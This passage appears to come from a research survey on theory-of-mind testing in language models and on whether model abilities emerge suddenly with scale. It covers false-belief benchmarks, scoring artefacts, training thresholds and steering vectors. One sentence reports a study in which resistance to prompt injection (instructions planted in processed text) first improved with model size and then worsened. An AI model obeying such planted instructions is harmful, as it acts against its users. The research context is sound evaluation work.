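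Writing out their reasoning helped the models most with the unaltered stories and with the trickster, but it lowered their scores on three of the alterations shown. In the last row, Esther finds a gift from her parents and can tell by shaking it that it contains something like chocolate truffles or licorice. The card says her parents are sure she will like it, and she once told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should conclude that the box contains truffles, although it really contains licorice. To see this, a model must combine all three clues. The models answered correctly about a quarter of the time when they wrote out their reasoning.

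When a model's written steps were correct, its final answer usually was too, so many of the errors probably arose in the reasoning. The percentages for individual models and alterations appear to be based on only about 8 to 14 answers each, and Nickel and colleagues did not test people on the altered stories. They also left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of the steps those models write.

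De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. All five passed the Sally–Anne test, and all but Grok-3-mini had a perfect score on the second-order version. The models made few errors on the Strange Stories. Ullman's altered stories had been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles.

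Claude with reasoning earned full marks on five of the seven alterations the researchers scored. With reasoning off, it earned 70% of the marks on the same five, while the other models earned 85% to 90%. The scoring was somewhat lenient. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box himself and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why, and still earned partial credit.

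Every model failed the remaining two alterations, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the second, Adu leaves the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The researchers reason that Adu will see the flower as soon as he looks around the room. The models answered that he would look where he had left it. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase version called the story "a classic false belief task".

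De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Comparing Claude with reasoning on and off supports the claim about reliability, but cannot settle whether the ability is new, because Claude with reasoning off has still had extensive post-training and is not a base model.

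Older benchmark results that they reproduce from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues suggest that reasoning can also lead a model to attribute false beliefs to characters whose beliefs are true. The benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, contains reworded Sally–Anne stories with true-belief controls. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and "effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

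| Model | False-belief stories (% correct) | True-belief controls (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |

A test-taker who always assumed that the character was mistaken would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's scores moved much closer to that pattern, while its average over both kinds of story stayed at 64%. More effort improved o1's score on the controls, so more reasoning does not always cause this shift. Older children who fail such controls may suspect a trick, and a model trained on many false-belief tests might similarly have learned to answer as if there were one.

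### What does a failed alteration prove?

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers often don't specify whether a model should match what people do or the computations by which they do it. They add that many tests also measure things other than theory of mind.

How to interpret a model's failure depends on whether the model is meant to match human behaviour or human computations. A model that makes the same mistakes as people matches their behaviour well, so judging a failure by that standard requires knowing how people do on the same item. When the standard is human computations, a mistake matters only if it shows that the model uses a different method from people, and a model with a perfect score might still use a different method.

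The models' error on the story of the flower on the suitcase could have several explanations. One is that they recognised a familiar test and gave the familiar answer. This would explain why they answered "the chest", which would be correct in an ordinary false-belief story, and why Claude described this story as a classic.

Another explanation is that the models lack knowledge about the physical world. In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the errors that models make on Ullman's altered tasks and, according to Keller and Eisenmann, traced many of them to gaps in this knowledge. A language model has never looked at a transparent bag, and may fail to infer that someone holding one sees its contents. When the researchers spelled out such implications, many of the errors disappeared. De Haan and colleagues similarly suggest that their two hardest stories are easy only for someone who can picture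 the room.

Their own results offer some support for this. All four reasoning models scored well on another of their stories, which involves a see-through shoe box. That story states that "you can see what is inside", while the stories about the flower leave the reader to work out what is visible. The stories differ in other ways too, so this difference may not explain the scores. A direct test would be to add to the flower story that Adu can see the top of the suitcase from the door. If the models then answered correctly, their original error would have been about what he could see, and there would be no evidence that they struggle to infer what he believes from what he sees. Both explanations could also be true, since a model that misses the relevance of a detail may fall back on the most familiar story.

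The wording may also be at fault. In the flower story, readers are told that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, and are then asked where he will look. This could reasonably mean where he will turn first, before he has looked around. Without human answers to the same story, it is hard to know how many people would share the models' reading. The scoring of the Strange Stories has a similar weakness. In one story, a clever boy playing hide-and-seek chooses the obvious hiding place. Some models raised the possibility that he was bluffing but concluded that he simply wanted the better cover. That answer makes sense, but it did not earn full marks.

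Failure on an altered story is good evidence that a model does not apply the right rule reliably, but much weaker evidence about why. Success rules out the shortcut that the alteration targets, but other shortcuts may remain. In *On the Role of Linguistic Features in LLM Performance*, Kozachenko, Guiomar and Stanczak found that models seem to rely on explicit descriptions of mental states as a cue. Across 2,860 stories, six models were right 74% to 95% of the time on complex stories that described mental states explicitly, and 51% to 77% of the time on simpler stories that left the reader to infer them.

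### Beyond false beliefs

Performance on false-belief tasks is a poor guide to the rest of theory of mind. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted or invented 46 kinds of task and tested 22 models on 8,513 items in Chinese and English. The models had to choose one of four answers to each question without writing out any reasoning. Llama 2, from 2023, was right about half the time. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, were right more than 80% of the time. On tasks from earlier benchmarks, scores clustered near 100%, so those tasks can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

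Results varied widely by type of task. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. On questions about what another person perceives, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores that low suggest a systematic error, and they fit the explanation that models fail the transparent-bag stories because they misjudge what people can see.

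Scores also varied within categories. The average was about 95% on one task about desires but about 60% on the Yummy–Yucky task, which comes from research on toddlers and concerns subjective preferences. A high overall score for "desire" may therefore be weak evidence that a model can tell when someone else's taste differs from the obvious one.

GPT-5.1 wrote most of the benchmark's questions, working from examples by the researchers. Human annotators then answered the questions independently, and the researchers revised or discarded those where their answers differed from GPT-5.1's. This could favour GPT-5.1, though Qwen3 models did about as well. The ban on written reasoning may also have lowered scores, as it did for some of the stories in Nickel and colleagues' study.

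Some of the earlier weaknesses faded quickly on the Strange Stories. Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared five models with people on an adapted version of the test. They varied the number of useful clues in each story and added irrelevant information to some. Earlier and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues, and the irrelevant information sometimes misled them. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested made few mistakes on stories of this kind.

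### Playing against an opponent

A model reading a story can rely on how the writer describes the characters, but in a game it has only the other player's choices to go on. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play two games against computer programs. ("Mentalization" is another name for using a theory of mind.) In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The program playing the employer tracked the player's habits and accounted for how its own choices would shape the player's expectations. A player did well over the 150 rounds by anticipating the program's choices.

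On a scale from 0 to 1, the 67 human players earned an average of 0.545 and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek's chat model earned 0.359 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned 0.371. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds and rarely changed its choice. When the researchers told the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, they all earned more, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level.

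Better earnings did not always mean better predictions. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves more accurately than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance, even though its earnings rose by more than half. The models may have gained at least part of the benefit by varying their choices, which made them harder to exploit whether or not they understood the opponent.

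The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 40 rounds against each of three increasingly sophisticated programs. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. GPT-5 did better, and it outscored people against all three. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, because people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had no time limit and received a written record of the last ten. The result shows that GPT-5 could exploit regularities in an opponent's choices under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would compare with a person who had the same record and time to study it.

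### Do the studies assume what they find?

In 2026, de Wynter objected to the whole approach, arguing that studies which assume models have human-like traits tend to find them. The comparison with children's ages shows how this could happen. A researcher who gives a model a children's test, marks it like a child's and reports the result as an age has assumed from the start that the model is like a child. A high score then looks like evidence of a human ability, even though the test's designers never needed to rule out the ways a machine might pass.

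One way to avoid this circularity is to define theory of mind by what a system does. Following the mathematician Alan Turing, De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it, and set aside whether any experience accompanies it. The claim that a model has a theory of mind then becomes a prediction about its answers to new and altered stories. Testing this prediction does not require assuming that the model resembles a person, and the prediction can fail, as it did for GPT-3.5 with the transparent bag.

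A functional definition supports only the behavioural claim, and it leaves researchers free to choose tests that a model is likely to pass. A stronger safeguard is to compare the theory-of-mind explanation directly with simpler ones. Sohail and colleagues did this by fitting several strategies to each player's choices in the inspection game. A strategy that takes account of the opponent's expectations fitted both people and GPT-5 best. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with ordinary instructions were best fitted by a strategy that learns from past rewards and does not represent the opponent at all. Even the best-fitting strategy did not fully capture how GPT-5 played, since simulations using it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

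## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

GPT-3.5 solved 20% of Kosinski's stricter false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. GPT-4 may have acquired an ability that GPT-3.5 lacked, or it may only have made fewer mistakes. Researchers have argued since 2022 about similar gaps in many other abilities, and part of the answer depends on how they score the tests.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This is emergence in the sudden sense, and nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' score curve. Wei and colleagues measure a model's size by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or by the amount of computation used to train it. The two usually grow together.

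One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

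Some techniques also helped only large models. In one, researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of confidence. This worked better than the usual methods only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that none of these sizes is fixed, because better training data could produce the same ability in a smaller model.

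### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰.

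| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test may not show any of the early progress. For example, the model in the second row would score zero on a 100-question test nearly a third of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

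Large gaps between the available model sizes also make improvement look more sudden. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The first step covers about one doubling in size and the second almost four, so accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling in the first step and 13 in the second.

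The same arithmetic applies to Kosinski's false-belief tasks, each of which required sixteen correct answers. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%. If errors were independent, the models would have answered about 90% and 98% of the individual questions correctly. If errors clustered in particular stories, those figures could be lower and further apart. Even so, much of the gap between the two models' task scores may come from the scoring rule.

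Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models grew, performance on the longer answers jumped when the researchers scored whole answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. They also generated more test questions, and even the smallest models did better than chance on the larger test.

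Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because a model gets no credit for the right option until that option becomes its most probable one. Suppose four models of increasing size give "blue" in Maxi's story a probability of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, while "green" stays at 0.17. The first three models answer wrongly and the fourth answers correctly, although the probability of "blue" rose by the same amount each time. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or whole-answer scoring.

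Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. Networks that reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with error below a chosen level. They do not claim that sudden emergence never happens. A jump in whole-answer accuracy can also matter in practice, even if the progress behind it was gradual, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the right answer.

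### Thresholds in pretraining loss

A model's predictions improve with more training text as well as with size, so a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

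On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and Chinese.

To find out whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. Another measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but it got no better than the score of a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25:

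(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

A model can therefore achieve the early improvement without any knowledge of the answers, by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments. They showed that jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score, but a steadily improving Brier score does not prove that the ability grew steadily.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters follows

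*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

where *L*∞ is a floor that no model can get below, and *N*₀ and α are constants. If an ability requires a loss below η, the model needs at least *N*₀ · (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters. The exponent makes this expensive. If α were 0.3, for example, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take a model about ten times as large.

Du and colleagues' evidence supports a threshold but not a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss was low enough. They did not rescore the word problems with continuous measures. The loss threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it cannot be used to predict the loss at which another developer's model would begin to improve.

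Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the delay on MMLU by itself, because RACE, a reading comprehension test with much the same format, was one of the eight tests that improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU improved later because it is harder, since it requires knowledge from many fields, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

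### Abrupt changes during training

Comparing finished models cannot show when each acquired an ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. Early in training, this ability improved abruptly in every model with more than one layer.

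At the same time, the models formed induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If a story has mentioned "Uncle Oskar", the head raises the probability of "Oskar" the next time "Uncle" appears. The head relies on a component in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. The rule works even on random sequences of tokens, so the model cannot have memorised the pairs.

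Olsson and colleagues changed the models' design in ways that affected when induction heads could form, and the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, places the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The advantage from context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. It ended at about the same level in models of different sizes, so comparing only the finished models would have shown no jump. The scoring objection does not apply here because the loss is a continuous measure.

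Experiments on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, support the connection. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), networks had to label an item by finding a matching example earlier in the prompt. At first they learned only to pick one of the two labels in the prompt at random. The loss then dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small transformer. Only three of them grew large, and together those three make up an induction head. When only those three could change during training, the head formed in the same way and slightly faster.

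Hong and Hong (2025) report a weaker result in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained one model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Its output changed abruptly from fragments to recognisable words, although its loss showed no corresponding change. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady improvement on single letters could have produced at least part of the shift.

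### Differences between training runs

Graphs of scores against model size usually show one training run at each size, but two runs on the same data can turn out differently because each starts from random weights. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks' scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

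As the networks grew, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. For example, if 30% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the third, the most common result changes from failure to success at the third size, even though the success rate rose by 15 percentage points each time. A researcher with only one run at each size could see a sharp jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

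Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring alone did not create them. There was also a real threshold. Successful runs first appeared in networks with at least three layers or at least two attention heads (components that use information from earlier tokens) per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

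Repeating the full training of a large language model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others reached or passed the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored around or above 25% with the same mixture.

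A score of zero on a four-option test means that a model did not give its answers in the required form. The split therefore mainly shows that learning the format can be all-or-nothing, and it is weaker evidence about the knowledge the exam is supposed to test.

### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Many of the tests behind the 2022 claim put a few solved examples in the prompt. A larger model may be better at picking up the pattern from these examples. It may also follow instructions better after instruction tuning. Krakauer and colleagues describe this explanation, in which one or two general skills improve predictably and raise scores on many tasks, without a separate new ability for each.

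The account fits some of Wei and colleagues' cases. In one study they cite, instruction tuning worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved that of much larger ones. A later study found the benefit in smaller models of a different design, which suggests that the size at which it appears is not fixed.

Researchers can test the explanation by giving a base model a task without solved examples. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' method of comparing the probabilities of two words makes this possible for false-belief stories, and a base model's success on them cannot be due to instruction tuning or solved examples. The model still depends on in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' broader sense, because it can learn where Maxi last saw his chocolate only from the story. In-context learning in that sense is part of understanding any story, so it cannot be an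 alternative to tracking beliefs.

### Abilities that worsen before they improve

Larger models sometimes do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected examples of this pattern. On six tasks, scores fell with size at first and then recovered. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the curves for all the declining tasks flat or U-shaped, so a size trend can depend heavily on the prompt.

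One explanation is that such problems contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one, and only the largest do what the question asks. In false-belief stories, the obvious distraction is to name the place where the object really is. Getachew and Saparov's finding that larger models did not always do better on questions about mental states would fit such a curve, though it could have other explanations.

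*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that performance on a prompt injection task, in which a model must not obey instructions planted in the text it is processing, improved with model size and then got worse. Its researchers are also cautious about a recovery that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on another contest task, because they were not sure that GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models. A curve drawn through different kinds of models may not show the effect of size.

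### A stricter definition

Krakauer and colleagues use the term "emergence" only when a model succeeds at a task and has also formed a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of how it works. Neither a high score nor a sudden rise is enough. They base this on physics, where an engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure, ignoring the positions of individual molecules.

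They list five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold:

- As the system grows, it develops a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly at some point, as in a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- What it has learned from one task works on others.

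Suddenness is one possible sign of emergence, not a requirement. Emergence is harder to show in a trained network than in water, because water molecules are alike and follow simple laws, while training adjusts each of the network's parameters to fit a rich body of text. A high score could come from many separately learned rules. Krakauer and colleagues compare such a system to a calculator, which outperforms people at arithmetic but cannot adapt one of its functions to a new kind of problem.

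To meet this standard, a model with a perfect score on Maxi's story would also need an internal representation of the characters' beliefs that it uses across different stories and questions. This representation could have developed gradually. Of the examples above, the induction head comes closest, since what it does can be described by a short rule that works on any tokens.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a broader definition of emergence. He considers the abilities of neural networks, such as recognising a cat in a picture, genuinely emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. By this definition, almost everything a large network learns is emergent, so calling an ability emergent does not help to decide whether a model represents beliefs or relies on shortcuts.

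### What can researchers forecast?

A model's average performance is easier to predict than its performance on individual tasks. Wei and colleagues note that loss has followed a smooth curve across more than seven orders of magnitude of training computation. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues found that overall loss fell predictably as models and training data grew, while scores on individual tasks often rose abruptly. Later work has repeatedly found the same contrast.

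Better measurements only partly solve the problem of forecasting new abilities. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were already giving higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores remained near chance. This revealed progress but did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures and large tests for forecasting. On eight of Du and colleagues' twelve tests, a forecaster could have extended the curve from the weaker models. On the other four, scores were flat before the threshold and gave no indication of where it lay.

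Given Zhao and colleagues' results, forecasting an ability requires estimating both the probability that a training run will acquire it and how well a successful run will perform. That takes many runs at each model size, which nobody can afford for the largest models. Average accuracy across all runs can also mislead. On a counting task, it fell over some ranges of model size while the average for successful runs kept rising. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

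On a false-belief task, a forecaster would do better to track the gap in probability between the wrong word and the right one than to count right answers. If the gap narrows steadily as models grow, it gives some warning of when they will start to answer correctly. But it may instead stay flat until the threshold, as the probability of the right option does on MMLU, in which case it would give no warning.

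## Which part of training gives rise to false-belief reasoning?

Trott, Jones and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), wrote the 192 stories that Kouwenhoven and colleagues later used. They wanted to know how much a learner can pick up about other people's beliefs from text alone. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 74.5% of the stories right. But OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions as well as to predict text, so the score could have come from pretraining or from post-training. Separating the two requires models whose developers release several sizes and the intermediate stages of training. In three studies from 2026, researchers gave the same stories to such models.

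### Forty-one open models

In the broadest of the three, Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. For each story they computed the log odds of the two places:

log odds = log *p*(start location) − log *p*(end location).

Positive log odds count as naming the start location.

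The researchers first tested whether a model's log odds depended on what the character knew, which is easier than answering correctly. Suppose the log odds are 3 when the character missed the move and 1 when she saw it. The model names the start location both times and so fails the true-belief control, but what she saw still affected its log odds. For each model, the researchers predicted the log odds from what the character saw, the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the story mentions the places. They then checked whether leaving out what she saw made the prediction worse. After correcting for 41 tests, they found an effect in 14 models, always in the right direction.

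The average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters both got the best score, 74.5%. GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, got the same score. People scored 82.7%.

Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy. Once size was taken into account, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a detectable effect. The average model trailed people by 26 points, so matching them at 8 points per tenfold increase would take about 3.3 such increases, or about 2,000 times as many parameters. But the trend is loose, and the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters did worse than the one with 13 billion. In an appendix, Trott and colleagues report on seven larger models, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with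 72 billion. What the character knew affected the answers of all seven, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the much smaller OLMo 2.

The human score depends on which participants are counted. In the original study, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, and each read one story. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The 613 who remained scored 82.7%. When the researchers kept the people who failed these questions and dropped only answers that named neither place, the score was 73.1%, slightly below the best models. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions also named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate for someone who reads the story properly.

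### Can the statistics of language explain people's answers?

If people learn about beliefs from language alone, a model trained on enough language might predict how they respond to each story. Trott and colleagues tested this by predicting whether each person would name the start location:

log [*P*(start) / *P*(end)] = *a* + *b* · (model's log odds) + *c* · (character saw the move) + terms for wording and order.

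If the model's log odds already captured the full effect of the character's knowledge on people, adding that knowledge separately would not improve the prediction, and *c* would be zero. In the researchers' phrase, the model would "explain away" the human effect.

What the character saw influenced people in a way that no model's probabilities captured. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much worse the fit gets when *c* is left out, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The statistic was at least 123 for each of the 41 models and at least 117 for each of the seven larger ones.

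This is only weak evidence that people rely on something besides language, such as social experience or an innate ability. A model's log odds are an imperfect measure of what a learner could learn from text. When one predictor in a regression is imperfect, a related predictor accounts for some of what it misses, so *c* could differ from zero even if people learned everything from language. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from story to story. Larger models' log odds predicted people's answers better, and a future model might pass the test.

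A model passing a false-belief test would not show that children learn about beliefs from text either. The models are trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so they could learn things from it that a child could not.

### Size and the word "thinks"

The models accounted much better for how the story's last sentence affects people's answers. People's odds of naming the start location were about 2.8 times as high when that sentence said what the character "thinks" instead of where she "goes", controlling for what the character had seen. Most models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. Text alone could therefore be enough to teach this bias.

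The habit makes sense given how people ordinarily speak. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model that learns from this pattern to expect a mistake whenever it reads "thinks" does better on false-belief stories but worse on the controls.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that this bias complicates the effect of size. Across 17 models from six families, larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on the controls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. Each percentage is based on 48 stories. The last column shows how much the character's knowledge changed the model's answers. It is the percentage of answers naming the start location when she missed the move, minus the percentage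 when she saw it.

| Parameters | Wording | False belief | True belief | Difference made by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes" | 25.0 | 77.1 | 2 points |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29.2 | 75.0 | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "goes" | 4.2 | 100.0 | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56.2 | 68.8 | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes" | 54.2 | 89.6 | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 93.8 | 18.8 | 13 points |
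| 32 billion | "goes" | 83.3 | 75.0 | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 97.9 | 35.4 | 33 points |

The largest model gets 97.9% of the false-belief stories with "thinks" right but only 35.4% of the matching controls. It names the start location in about two-thirds of the stories in which the character watched the object leave it. Someone who saw only the false-belief score would greatly overestimate the model. (Kouwenhoven and colleagues write at one point that "thinks" hurts performance on false beliefs, but their own table shows the opposite for every size.)

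Model size has a different effect in the last column, where a model that always named the start location, or named it whenever "thinks" appeared, would score zero. With "goes", the difference grows from 2 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. With "thinks", it also grows overall, though not steadily. Larger models' answers therefore depend more on what the character saw, but these models are also more likely to answer as if she were mistaken. People's accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a difference of about 65 points, compared with an average of 46 for the largest model across the two wordings.

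The best OLMo 2 model differs between the two studies. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' table, the 32-billion-parameter model averages 73% across the four kinds of story, and the 13-billion-parameter model averages 64%. In Trott and colleagues' study, the 13-billion-parameter model came first. The researchers calculated word probabilities slightly differently and may also have tested different stages of the base models. Either difference could affect the scores when a model gives the two places similar probabilities.

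The word "thinks" can also mislead a model about someone who could not be mistaken. In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage, and while he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, changed the last sentence to be about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the …", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model tended to favour the garage. It leaned further toward the garage when David had missed the move, although that does not affect what Marta knows. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake when Ullman asked it about the person who moved the object. These errors suggest that the 13-billion model does not properly separate the two characters' beliefs, even though it gets nearly all the false-belief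 stories with "thinks" right.

### The "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether something inside a model drives this bias. They used OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, in its instruction-tuned version, whose answers changed sharply with the wording. The model read pairs of stories that differed only in whether the last sentence said what the character thinks or what she does. At a given layer, the researchers took the activations at the last token of each story and subtracted one set from the other:

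"think" vector = activations with "thinks" − activations with "goes".

This is a steering vector. When the model read a new story, the researchers added the vector to its activations at that layer, or subtracted it, and recorded the answers. To keep information about a scenario from leaking into its own test, they built each vector from the other eleven scenarios. The vector worked best in layers 10 to 12, where it had these effects on accuracy:

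| Story | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes" | Rises | Falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | Falls | Falls |
| True belief, "goes" | Falls | Rises |
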